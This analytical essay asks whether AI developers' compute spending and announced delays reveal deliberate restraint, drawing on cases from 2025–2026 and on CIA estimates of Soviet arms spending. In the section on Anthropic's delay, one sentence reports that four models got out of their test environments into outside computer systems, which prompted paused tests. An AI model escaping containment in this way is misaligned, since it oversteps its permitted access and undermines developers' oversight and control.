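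Many people suspected that demand for AI was weakening. Microsoft's chief executive had recently conceded that AI had not yet produced much measurable value, and the gap between the industry's spending and its earnings was widening. But the bank UBS, in an analysis also reported by Quartz, found little support for a sudden lull in demand. It thought Microsoft had committed to too much in the initial rush. Microsoft's spending on leased facilities had grown 6.7-fold in two years, or about 2.6-fold a year, and its lease obligations had reached roughly $175 billion. A company expanding that fast can drop some early projects and still grow quickly.

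Some AI forecasters went further and took the cancellations as a sign that OpenAI's private expectations were more modest than its public ones. They reasoned that Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, so it had to know how much OpenAI expected to need. If OpenAI really believed that AI would match humans at most work by 2027, it would be asking for as much compute as it could get, and Microsoft would be building instead of canceling.

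The inference is weak because it treats one supplier's plans as the customer's. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* described reports that Microsoft had failed to provide as much compute as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had loosened its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft and announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers with other partners. When a large customer takes its future orders elsewhere, its old supplier needs fewer buildings. Microsoft could therefore have cancelled projects because OpenAI wanted more compute, the opposite of what the forecasters inferred.

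Spending didn't fall afterward. The five big cloud companies raised their combined capital expenditure about 1.7-fold in 2025, and the power capacity of the data centers that OpenAI rents roughly tripled. The combined figure rules out a general retreat, but it can't show whether Microsoft or Amazon individually built less than it otherwise would have, so UBS may well have been right about Microsoft. OpenAI's growth makes it unlikely that its executives were quietly planning for less compute, though it doesn't show when they expected human-level AI.

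The best early evidence that demand was not fading came from OpenAI, in the same month as Microsoft's cancellations. On 27 February, Altman said that a shortage of chips was delaying the rollout of GPT-4.5. *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Nvidia's newest chips were sold out until October. If demand had been fading, the wait for those chips would have been getting shorter, and landlords would have struggled to find new tenants for the sites Microsoft gave up.

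Two months later, Altman said that OpenAI was no longer short of compute for research, where good data had become the scarcer input. According to Deciphr AI's notes, he said compute no longer limited "the best models we can produce". This only seemed to contradict his earlier statement, because OpenAI could have enough chips to train its best model and still have too few to let all its customers use it. An observer therefore has to ask which activity a reported shortage affects.

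### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the training compute of the previous one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *AI in 2025* put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer noted that the reversal seemed to support headlines saying that scaling was dead. OpenAI, the largest developer, could also have cited the reversal as evidence of restraint, because it had apparently cut the input that the 2023 letter proposed limiting.

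OpenAI had in fact found a way to improve its models with less compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training scores the results and adjusts the model so that successful approaches become more likely. Around September 2024, developers worked out how to use this to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until then, post-training had used only about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining.

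Epoch AI illustrated the savings with a hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling post-training now improves the model at least as much as tripling pretraining, but it costs another $4 million rather than another $400 million. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods also let the developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, which would reduce its total spending from $202 million to $22 million.

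Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself should have given an even better model, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't have time. Reinforcement learning on a very large model needs slow, expensive experiments and a large supply of suitable problems, and OpenAI was losing ground to competitors. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that the model was already behind rivals on the day it came out. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and *AI in 2025* argued that no developer could profitably serve a model of that size in 2025 with the hardware then available. A smaller model was the fastest way to catch up, so competition, rather than restraint, caused the fall in training compute.

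Later data support this account. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, according to figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 and that IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. Epoch AI lists o3 among the models that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded from the pretraining losses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI was still working on new base models during this time. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the product of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist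 says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

In 2025, an observer could have avoided the mistake by looking at capability and total research compute. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was rising by 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These figures come from press reports of the company's projections and are uncertain, but they would have to be very wrong for spending to have fallen.

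The episode also shows that a compute threshold can fail badly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.55 times a year, far below the 2.3 times a year at which restraint would stand out among the largest runs. The largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they often didn't produce the best models. An analyst who charted only the best models could therefore have concluded that developers were showing restraint when they were racing.

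Epoch AI expected the savings to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training budget would match a $20 million pretraining budget after four months, and each further tripling would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's lower pretraining losses since GPT-5.3 are consistent with that prediction but don't confirm it, because better methods can also lower the loss.

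### The usage limits of 2026

In late March 2026, customers of several AI companies were getting less for the same money. Some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that Anthropic had told subscribers their allowances would run down faster at peak hours, and had stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how its coding assistant thinks. OpenAI was closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

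Beck, in *Starving Genies*, argued by elimination that this was a business decision. Google and Amazon design their own chips and Anthropic has a preferential supply deal, yet all three cut limits, so he ruled out a chip shortage. Problems with buildings, cooling or power would have hit companies in different places at different times. Money wasn't short, because investors were willing to pay the bills. The remaining constraint, he concluded, was those investors' patience. The companies, which he called a "model cartel", were at the same stage and depended on the same class of investor, so even without an agreement they would all have had to show at the same moment that they were heading toward a profit.

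The argument about chips fails because companies that design their own chips still have to compete for room in TSMC's factories, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power, told Scientific American that memory was also short and that the few companies able to build new memory factories were fully booked. Demand also rose for every provider at once. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs nearly 100 times the compute. A shortage and a surge in demand that affected all providers would produce the simultaneous cuts that Beck took as proof of a common business motive.

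Heim also explained why companies responded to the shortage by limiting usage instead of raising prices. A subscriber who pays $20 a month can use far more than $20 worth of compute, and companies wanted everybody to still be able to use the product. An observer who followed only subscription prices would have missed the shortage, although chip rental prices were already rising.

One of Beck's readers replied that long sessions, in which an AI agent works through many steps, had been cut harder than single questions, and took this as a sign of limited infrastructure. It fits Beck's theory just as well, because a flat subscription also loses the most money on long sessions. The peak-hour rule is better evidence of a chip shortage, because a company that has already paid for its chips saves little by leaving them idle at night, and rationing by time of day makes sense mainly when there are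 too few chips for the busiest hours. Anthropic's agreement in May to rent all of Colossus 1 also suggests a shortage, since renting it would be odd for a company that mainly wanted to impress investors with its thrift.

Heim said that a developer that builds too much has spent huge sums on unused capacity, and that nobody can forecast demand well enough to build the right amount. Anthropic's shortage in 2026 thus partly reflected how cautiously it had ordered in previous years. An observer can easily miss this financial caution, because by the time customers notice the shortage, the company really can't get more chips.

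None of this slowed research in any obvious way. Heim cited reports that about 60% of developers' compute went to research and development. At Anthropic, the estimated minimum share for training, research and internal use was higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, so the company was rationing customers while giving research a larger share of a growing total. A developer that wanted to pace itself would have moved compute from research to customers, who might have noticed only more generous limits.

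### How often restraint was the right answer

Inferring deliberate restraint would have been wrong in all four episodes. OpenAI came closest to it when it held GPT-4 for six months before release, but that period ended before the first episode began. Microsoft chose to give up data centers, but apparently for ordinary commercial reasons.

Restraint explained none of these four episodes, but that is weak evidence about how often it causes slowdowns in general. Even if the four were a random sample of independent cases, restraint could cause 53% of slowdowns and there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in four, since (1 − 0.53)^4 ≈ 0.05. The cases are not independent, because a shortage of chips contributed to at least three of them. They are also not random, because they were chosen for looking like restraint and later turning out to have other causes. A different selection would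 give a different count. For example, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks over safety concerns and was still holding back its largest planned training run. If OpenAI's explanation is true, adding that case would make the count one in five.

A list like this also leaves out restraint that nobody noticed. If a developer had moved a tenth of its chips from capability research to safety work in 2024 and told no one, its spending would not have dipped, it would not have canceled any leases, and its customers would not have complained. We can't tell how many such cases there were by counting visible slowdowns.

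## Reading intent from spending: Soviet arms and AI compute

In 1983, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported that Soviet military spending had grown much more slowly since the mid-1970s, and that weapons purchases had almost stopped growing. Its analysts could see much of what the Soviet Union built but couldn't hear the discussions behind it, so they had to infer whether the country was holding back or had reached its limits.

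### How the CIA estimated Soviet spending

The CIA didn't trust the defense budget that the Soviet government published, so it worked from the forces it could observe. Analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to count missiles, ships, aircraft and troops. They then estimated what each item cost and added up the results:

spending = sum of (quantity of each item × its price)

They used constant 1970 ruble prices so that inflation wouldn't look like a military buildup. The estimate therefore tracked the quantity of weapons more closely than the resources used to make them. For example, a factory might build 100 missiles a year at an assumed price of 10 million rubles each. If missiles became harder to make and the real cost rose to 12 million each, the estimate would stay at 1 billion rubles even though the factory used a fifth more resources. Research was harder to estimate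 than production because its output can't be counted in satellite images.

The CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending 1973-82* (1984), a declassified memo that updated the 1983 findings, put total spending at about 650 billion rubles. Spending grew about 6% a year from 1973 to 1976, then less than 2% a year through 1982. Six years of 2% growth would leave spending about 21% lower than six years of 6% growth (1.02^6 / 1.06^6 ≈ 0.79). Weapons procurement, which had driven the earlier growth, grew little or not at all after 1976, and research and development became the main source of growth. But procurement was still nearly half of defense spending, so the Soviet Union kept adding and modernizing weapons even though procurement spending was barely growing.

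Western governments were slow to recognize the change. Mather's *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low* described a confidential NATO study of early 1984 that also dated the slowdown to 1976 and found that spending had since grown at less than half the rate the West had supposed. Guidry (1985) reported that the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) both considered procurement virtually flat from 1977 to 1983. They still disagreed about 1983 itself, the most important year for judging whether the slowdown was over. The DIA saw a substantial increase that year, and the CIA a much smaller one.

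### Why Soviet spending slowed

The rival explanations closely match the causes of an AI slowdown. Soviet factories may have struggled to produce new weapons, which would be a technical limit. The economy may have been too weak to support faster growth. Or the leadership may have decided it had enough weapons, which would be equivalent to deliberate restraint.

Soviet spending on intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers fell about 6% a year from 1976 to 1982, or 31% in total. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on these weapons, so an observer could easily have mistaken the decline for restraint. The CIA attributed part of the decline in strategic spending to a familiar cycle, in which costs fall temporarily while factories finish old weapons and prepare to build new ones. It could already see the next generation of weapons in late development.

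If the cycle had been the main cause, procurement should have recovered once the new weapons reached production, but it hardly did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the two agencies told Congress in 1986 that procurement had grown only 1% a year during most of the period from 1974 to 1985. Total military spending had grown 2% a year, down from 4% in the preceding decade. A gap between generations of weapons is unlikely to last that long.

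The economic explanation fits these figures better. *Gorbachev's Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that growth in Soviet gross national product (GNP) fell from an average of 4% a year in 1969–75 to 2% in 1975–85. Growth in military spending also fell from 4% to 2%, so the military's share of the economy barely changed, as one would expect if the leadership gave the armed forces a fixed share of output. The magazine cited CIA analyses that attributed a leveling off in procurement of all types of weapons to the economic slowdown. Bottlenecks at particular factories would more likely have affected only some types.

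But keeping the military's share fixed is also a decision. The CIA estimated that defense took 13% to 14% of GNP in 1982. If military spending had kept growing 6% a year after 1976 and GNP had been the same, the share would have been about 17%. Soviet consumers would have had less, but a government that controlled most of the economy could probably have imposed that on them. When such a government says it can't afford more missiles, it partly means that it would rather spend the money on something else.

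*Sitting on bayonets* (Becker, 1985), a study for the research organization RAND, weighed technical problems, economic bottlenecks and policy decisions. Becker concluded that economic issues were at stake, whether or not the leadership had also revised its military doctrine. That is sensible, but it leaves open whether the doctrine had changed, which would matter most for judging intent. A leadership that bought fewer weapons because it no longer thought it needed them might have kept spending low after the economy recovered, while one that was only short of money would have resumed the buildup.

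Later historical work gives the policy explanation more support. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* relays the argument that Soviet leaders had begun to retrench before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. On this account, they had already capped the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 they had privately abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, by which Moscow claimed the right to intervene in allied communist countries. This suggests that the slowdown was at least partly deliberate. But what Soviet leaders would have decided in a healthy economy remains uncertain, even with evidence that the CIA lacked.

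Gorbachev later made the problem easier by promising to cut the military budget by 14.2%, a figure that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency could compare with the measures he had announced. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* reported their estimate that leaving Afghanistan, carrying out the missile treaty and making the announced troop cuts would provide less than half of the reduction. The rest would require deep cuts in research and development for future weapons. The agencies now had to infer only whether Moscow was doing what it had promised, not whether it meant to spend less. A developer that announced a limit on compute for capability research would give outsiders the same advantage, if they could measure that compute.

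### If developers believed their own forecasts

Analysts of AI sometimes make a similar inference about beliefs. They argue that developers would buy far more compute if they really expected AI to match the best human experts within a few years. Some forecasters applied this reasoning to OpenAI when Microsoft canceled data center plans in 2025. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the argument to Amodei, who had a hunch that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic was being conservative about compute when such a system could be worth trillions of dollars.

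Amodei replied that he was much less sure about revenue than about the technology. The models might be ready in one or two years, but customers still had to adopt them, and new drugs would need trials and approval. He thought trillions in revenue might follow a year or two later, or possibly five, though he was skeptical that it would take that long. A developer has to order its data centers a year or two in advance, before it knows how long the revenue will take to arrive.

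Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of the year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would also be ruinous, as would tenfold growth that came a year late.

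His simplified model of the industry makes it possible to work out the size of the risk. Half of a developer's compute serves customers and half goes to training, and each dollar spent on serving customers supports three dollars of revenue. A developer that spends K on compute can then earn at most 1.5K, so with demand D its annual profit, ignoring other costs, is

profit = min(D, 1.5K) − K

The table shows how this applies to three possible orders for the end of 2027, in billions of dollars per year, assuming the developer keeps the half-and-half split.

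| Compute ordered | Revenue grows 10× a year (D = 1,000) | Revenue grows 5× a year (D = 250) | 10× growth comes a year late (D = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 667 | +333 | −417 | −567 |
| 200 | +100 | +50 | −100 |
| 100 | +50 | +50 | 0 |

Suppose the developer gives the fastest growth a 70% chance and each of the others 15%. The largest order has the highest expected profit, about $86 billion a year, compared with $62.5 billion for the middle one, but it has a 30% chance of losing more than $400 billion a year. Anthropic's mid-2026 reserves of about $132 billion would cover a full year of the middle order's worst loss, but less than four months of even the smaller loss on the largest order. A developer that has to survive would therefore order $200 billion of compute, 70% less than it would buy if it were certain of the fastest growth. It would do this even though it thought the fastest growth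 was more likely than not and had no wish to slow down.

Patel was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that a developer with a country of geniuses could put them to work on AI research or have them start companies, without waiting for a bank or a drugmaker to become a customer. He also argued that a trillion-dollar order would be worthwhile if a competitor was making one. Both are good reasons to buy more compute, but neither ensures that the developer can pay for it on time. A research breakthrough brings in no money until somebody buys the result, and the competitor could go bankrupt too. Amodei's reply shows that modest purchases are consistent with short timelines. But a chief executive who privately expected slower progress could give the same answer, so the reply doesn't establish that Amodei holds the beliefs he describes.

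In the same interview, Patel asked about Amodei's earlier claim that Anthropic was scaling compute more responsibly than its competitors. Amodei explained that by "responsibly" he meant working out the financial risks carefully, and that he was not referring to the absolute amount. He also said that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to the biggest companies in the field. His concern was avoiding bankruptcy, but an observer looking for restraint could easily read the word "responsible" in a 2026 interview as an early commitment to pacing.

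The second detail is that, according to Amodei, a developer chooses its total compute first, and demand then largely determines how much is left for research. If demand is higher than expected, research gets less compute and profits rise, while if it is lower, researchers have plenty of compute and the company loses money. An ordinary underestimate of demand would therefore produce both a falling research share and an unexpected profit. Amodei added that research has diminishing returns. Raising its share from 50% to 70% gives researchers only 1.4 times as much compute, and the money may do more good elsewhere. So even an unrestrained developer will give research much less compute than it could.

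### The value of waiting

Uncertainty can delay an investment that would be profitable on average, even for a company in no danger of bankruptcy. This happens when the company can't recover the investment and will know more if it waits. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open the "option value of waiting."

Suppose a data center costs $100 billion. Next year the developer will learn whether it is worth $180 billion, with a probability of 60%, or $40 billion, with a probability of 40%. If it builds now, the expected gain is

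0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 40 − 100 = $24 billion

If it waits, it builds only after good news and gains 180 − 100 = $80 billion in that case. With a 10% discount for the year's delay, waiting is worth

0.6 × 80 / 1.1 ≈ $43.6 billion

The developer should wait unless a year's delay would cost it more than about $20 billion, for instance in customers lost to a competitor. In AI, falling a year behind may cost a developer much more than that.

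The result depends on the investment being irreversible. If the developer could sell an unwanted data center for $90 billion, building now would be worth 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 90 − 100 = $44 billion, and waiting would gain it almost nothing. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the possible values were $200 billion and $10 billion, the average would still be $124 billion, but waiting would be worth about $54.5 billion instead of $43.6 billion. A developer can therefore postpone an order because its forecasts have become less certain, without becoming more pessimistic or more concerned about safety.

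A developer worried about irreversible commitments should be willing to pay extra for compute it can give up. Anthropic's short-term rentals and its cancellable lease of Colossus 1 fit that pattern. But a developer that expected to slow down later would also value a short contract, so flexible leases don't rule out future restraint.

### GATE and the $25 trillion optimum

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, calculates how much the world should invest in AI, which is a more formal way to ask whether it invests less than it could. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms. Together these produce effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks that people do for pay, and do them more cheaply. Output then grows, and some of it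 goes back into AI.

GATE assumes a single benevolent planner who divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximize the present value of all future consumption. The model includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand chips and other capital quickly. Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of gross world product. Actual AI capital expenditure was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do all their work even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous sum.

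One possible explanation for the gap is that investors think AI will never automate most work. Potlogea and Ho tested a version of this by adding an even chance that AI can automate no more than 30% of tasks. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, which on its own had barely changed the result. With both changes, optimal investment fell to around 15% of gross world product, or roughly $16 trillion. Disbelief alone would therefore explain the gap only if investors were much more doubtful than that.

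Risk aversion probably explains more than GATE implies. The model's planner controls the whole world economy and can't go bankrupt, whereas a developer that orders too much compute can. GATE has no separate companies, lenders or competitors, so it can't represent the risk of ruin that Amodei described.

The model already includes adjustment costs, but they may be too low. Chip factories take years to build, and no amount of money could have bought $25 trillion worth of AI chips and data centers in 2025. When Patel pressed Amodei about spending $10 trillion from mid-2027, Amodei similarly said that the world could not produce that much compute. A real planner with the same chip factories would have had to settle for a much smaller program.

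The model may also be wrong in other ways. By default it predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. It leaves out the supply of training data and doesn't separately model the robots needed for physical work. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, criticized its use of a single constant for how far human labor and AI depend on each other. If that relationship changes as AI spreads, the value of automating another task could differ greatly from what the model assumes. Potlogea and Ho treated the results as qualitative and said it was hard to identify the main reason for the gap.

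Their list of possible reasons also included future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, and investors' tendency to expect normal conditions or follow one another. It didn't include deliberate restraint, which was reasonable in June 2025, before the industry's calls for pacing. But even now, the comparison would reveal little about restraint. If developers had voluntarily cut total AI investment by a fifth, from $1.25 trillion to $1 trillion, it would have fallen from 5% of GATE's optimum to 4%, a difference far too small to detect with so many other possible explanations.

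GATE also compares actual investment with what would be best for everyone, whereas identifying restraint requires comparing it with what would serve the developer's own commercial interest. The level that is best for everyone can be higher or lower than the level that is best for the developer. Potlogea and Ho noted that the case for more investment has to be weighed against AI's harms to others, which could make the best level for everyone lower than the model implies. A developer might then invest far less than the level GATE calculates as best, but still more than a planner who took those harms into account would.

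### Many buyers, no single intention

Outsiders couldn't establish the Soviet Union's intentions from its total military spending, even though it had one leadership and one military budget. AI investment is the sum of decisions by developers, cloud companies, chip makers and lenders, each with its own forecasts and fears. Reading intent from that total treats these companies as a single decision-maker, like the planner in GATE.

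The industry's total spending can imply a growth forecast that no single company would stake its survival on. Amodei told Patel that the industry was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which would mean about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He used this to argue that the industry's purchases matched his expectations. But if ten companies each bought $400 billion of compute to protect themselves against both a compute shortage and financial ruin, the total would be $4 trillion without any of them risking the company on rapid growth.

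Growth in total compute purchases can also hide a slowdown by the largest developer. Suppose one developer buys 100 units of compute and doubles its purchases each year, while a smaller one buys 10 units and quadruples them. After a year they buy 200 and 40, and the total has grown 2.18-fold, from 110 to 240. If the larger developer then limits its growth to 1.8-fold, the two buy 360 and 160 the following year, and the total grows 2.17-fold, to 520. The total's growth rate hardly changes because the faster-growing developer now accounts for a larger share of purchases.

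Competition makes the total an even weaker guide to what the companies want. Suppose two developers can each buy either 100 or 60 units of compute. Each rates the outcome 4 if both buy 60 and 3 if both buy 100. If only one buys 100, it rates the outcome 5 and the other rates it 1. Each is better off buying 100 whatever its competitor does, so together they buy 200, even though both would prefer to buy 60 each. The total would also be 200 if neither wanted to slow down.

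## Delays that companies say they chose

Observers can't infer a developer's intentions from its total spending, but its executives can state them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training or held back models and said they had chosen to. Such an announcement is less credible if a company whose model was late for some other reason could have made it just as easily.

### Which statements cost something

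Diplomats have a similar problem, since a government that plans to attack has good reason to promise peace. They put more trust in costly signals, which are expensive to fake. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by CSET, applies this idea to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays:

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
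| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does next | Building test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does next | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At once, but later conduct can recover some of it | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

Since mid-2025, Anthropic has run filters that block answers about biological weapons. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quoted Amodei saying that for some models the filters cost close to 5% of what Anthropic spends on serving customers. This is an installment cost, and outsiders can check that Anthropic is still paying it by testing whether the filters still block such answers.

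Other statements require companies to give up almost nothing. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. According to Tech Trenches, the post set no threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise takes effect only if Anthropic changes its mind, so outsiders could hardly ever tell if the company broke it.

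Whether a delay works as a costly signal depends on three amounts. Let D be what the delay costs the developer in revenue and lost lead, S the value it places on the extra safety, and B what it gains if outsiders believe it is holding back. A developer that cares about safety will delay if D − S is less than B. For one that doesn't care, S is zero, so it will delay only if D is less than B. The delay therefore separates the two only if

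D − S < B < D

If the delay costs $2 billion and a reputation for caution is worth $3 billion, both developers will delay, and outsiders learn nothing about S. A developer whose chips are late has D close to zero because it couldn't have started anyway, so it gains by calling the wait a precaution. The same is true if nobody can see whether the delay took place. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a sender can give a signal without doing what the signal stands for.

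In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argued that sunk costs work badly for this, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being trusted until it is strong enough to attack, so it would willingly accept the same losses. Similarly, a developer that plans to race ahead would gain much if rivals slowed down and legislators relaxed, and a one-time sacrifice doesn't change what it will want to do afterward.

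Patell and Guest added that a sender's aims can change, because new people take over or the same people change their minds. Anthropic's written commitments have already changed. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in 2025 without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the new version at any time. A public promise constrains a company only if breaking it would hurt the company,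 and these changes didn't stop investors from valuing Anthropic at over $1 trillion by November.

### Two accounts of Anthropic's delay

Anthropic first disclosed its delayed pretraining run on 26 October 2026, among the risk factors in the public filing for its stock market listing. Amodei described the delay again in his essay of 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The two accounts probably describe the same decision, but they differ in emphasis.

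| | Filing, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Purpose | Protecting model weights and other intellectual property from theft | Protecting model weights and improving alignment |
| Main audience | People deciding whether to buy shares | The public and legislators |
| Cost | Training pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind competitors | A substantial sacrifice in an industry where US leads last a few months |

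Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Theft of the weights would be a commercial disaster for Anthropic, so a company that cared only about profit would also protect them, and might well delay a training run to do so. By the definition of restraint used here, the part of the delay meant to secure the weights is ordinary business caution. A delay to work on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, is a better candidate for restraint, although customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

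Anthropic may have given each audience the reason that audience would find most persuasive, or it may have added the alignment work after October. Both accounts can be true, but an observer who read only the filing would have had less reason to describe the delay as restraint.

The dates are also vague. A delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, could last anywhere from 6 to 13 weeks. Press reports made it harder to tell what had stopped. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported a halt in its headline, though the company had said it delayed the start of pretraining. A postponed start need not cause a sudden drop in Anthropic's compute use. Small-scale research continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

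Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had caused the delay. If so, the delay wasn't just for fixing a problem, which makes deliberate restraint more plausible. But observers also lose a useful check, because they can't compare the date of the decision with the date of an incident. The filing described a separate pause that did follow an incident. After four Anthropic models got out of their test environments and into outside computer systems, the company suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

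### What the filing can prove

Tech Trenches objected that outsiders can't confirm the delay and that Anthropic alone decides when it ends. These objections apply to both dates. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and Amodei has said Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Tech Trenches still accepted that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

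Under US law, people who buy newly listed shares can sue over a materially false statement in the registration filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over a misleading essay by the head of a listed company generally have to prove that he knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. The filing is therefore more reliable evidence than the essay that Anthropic postponed a run, even though its account is shorter and vaguer.

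A company's statement that it chose to delay is much weaker evidence about the reason for the delay than about the delay itself. Suppose the training data would not have been ready until December, and the company used the wait to improve its security. It could call the whole period a security delay, and an investor would struggle to prove that the data had mattered more. Even the company's executives may disagree about which reason was decisive.

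Companies also have a legal incentive to mention anything that might go wrong. Disclosing the risks limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, John Coffee of Columbia Law School said in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Anthropic devoted 93 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Long lists are normal in IPO filings, the finance professor Jay Ritter said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Listing the delay as a risk suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought investors might complain if they weren't told about it, but it doesn't commit the company to further delays.

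The rest of the filing is evidence against a general policy of restraint. Mowshowitz concluded from it on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic would not pace itself unless the whole industry did, except by admitting outside evaluators. If that reading is right, Anthropic didn't regard its postponed run as pacing when it wrote the filing. Five weeks later, Amodei described the same run as one of the first steps toward the law he wanted, and he hoped to formalize those steps over time.

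Anthropic also kept releasing models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches contrasted these releases, which arrived on schedule, with the training run that nobody could see. But these models, like Opus 5.5 in September, came from earlier training, and the postponed run will affect only products in 2027. The contrast does show that Anthropic arranged the delay so that it would lose little or nothing in its first quarter as a listed company.

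A lack of chips probably didn't cause the delay. Even a training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used, would occupy one million H100 equivalents for about 23 days at the speed assumed earlier. Anthropic had at least that many at the end of 2025 and has added many since. It could have found the chips in November, though perhaps only by diverting them from serving customers.

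Anthropic may have lacked a place to train that met its own new rules. It had begun to require highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that it had raised its security and safety standards for the next generation. A developer that raises its own standard will often be unready by that standard. It is then both unready and waiting by choice, because its decision to raise the standard made it unready. Whether the delay shows deliberate restraint depends on whether the developer would have raised the standard for commercial reasons alone.

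### How much six weeks costs

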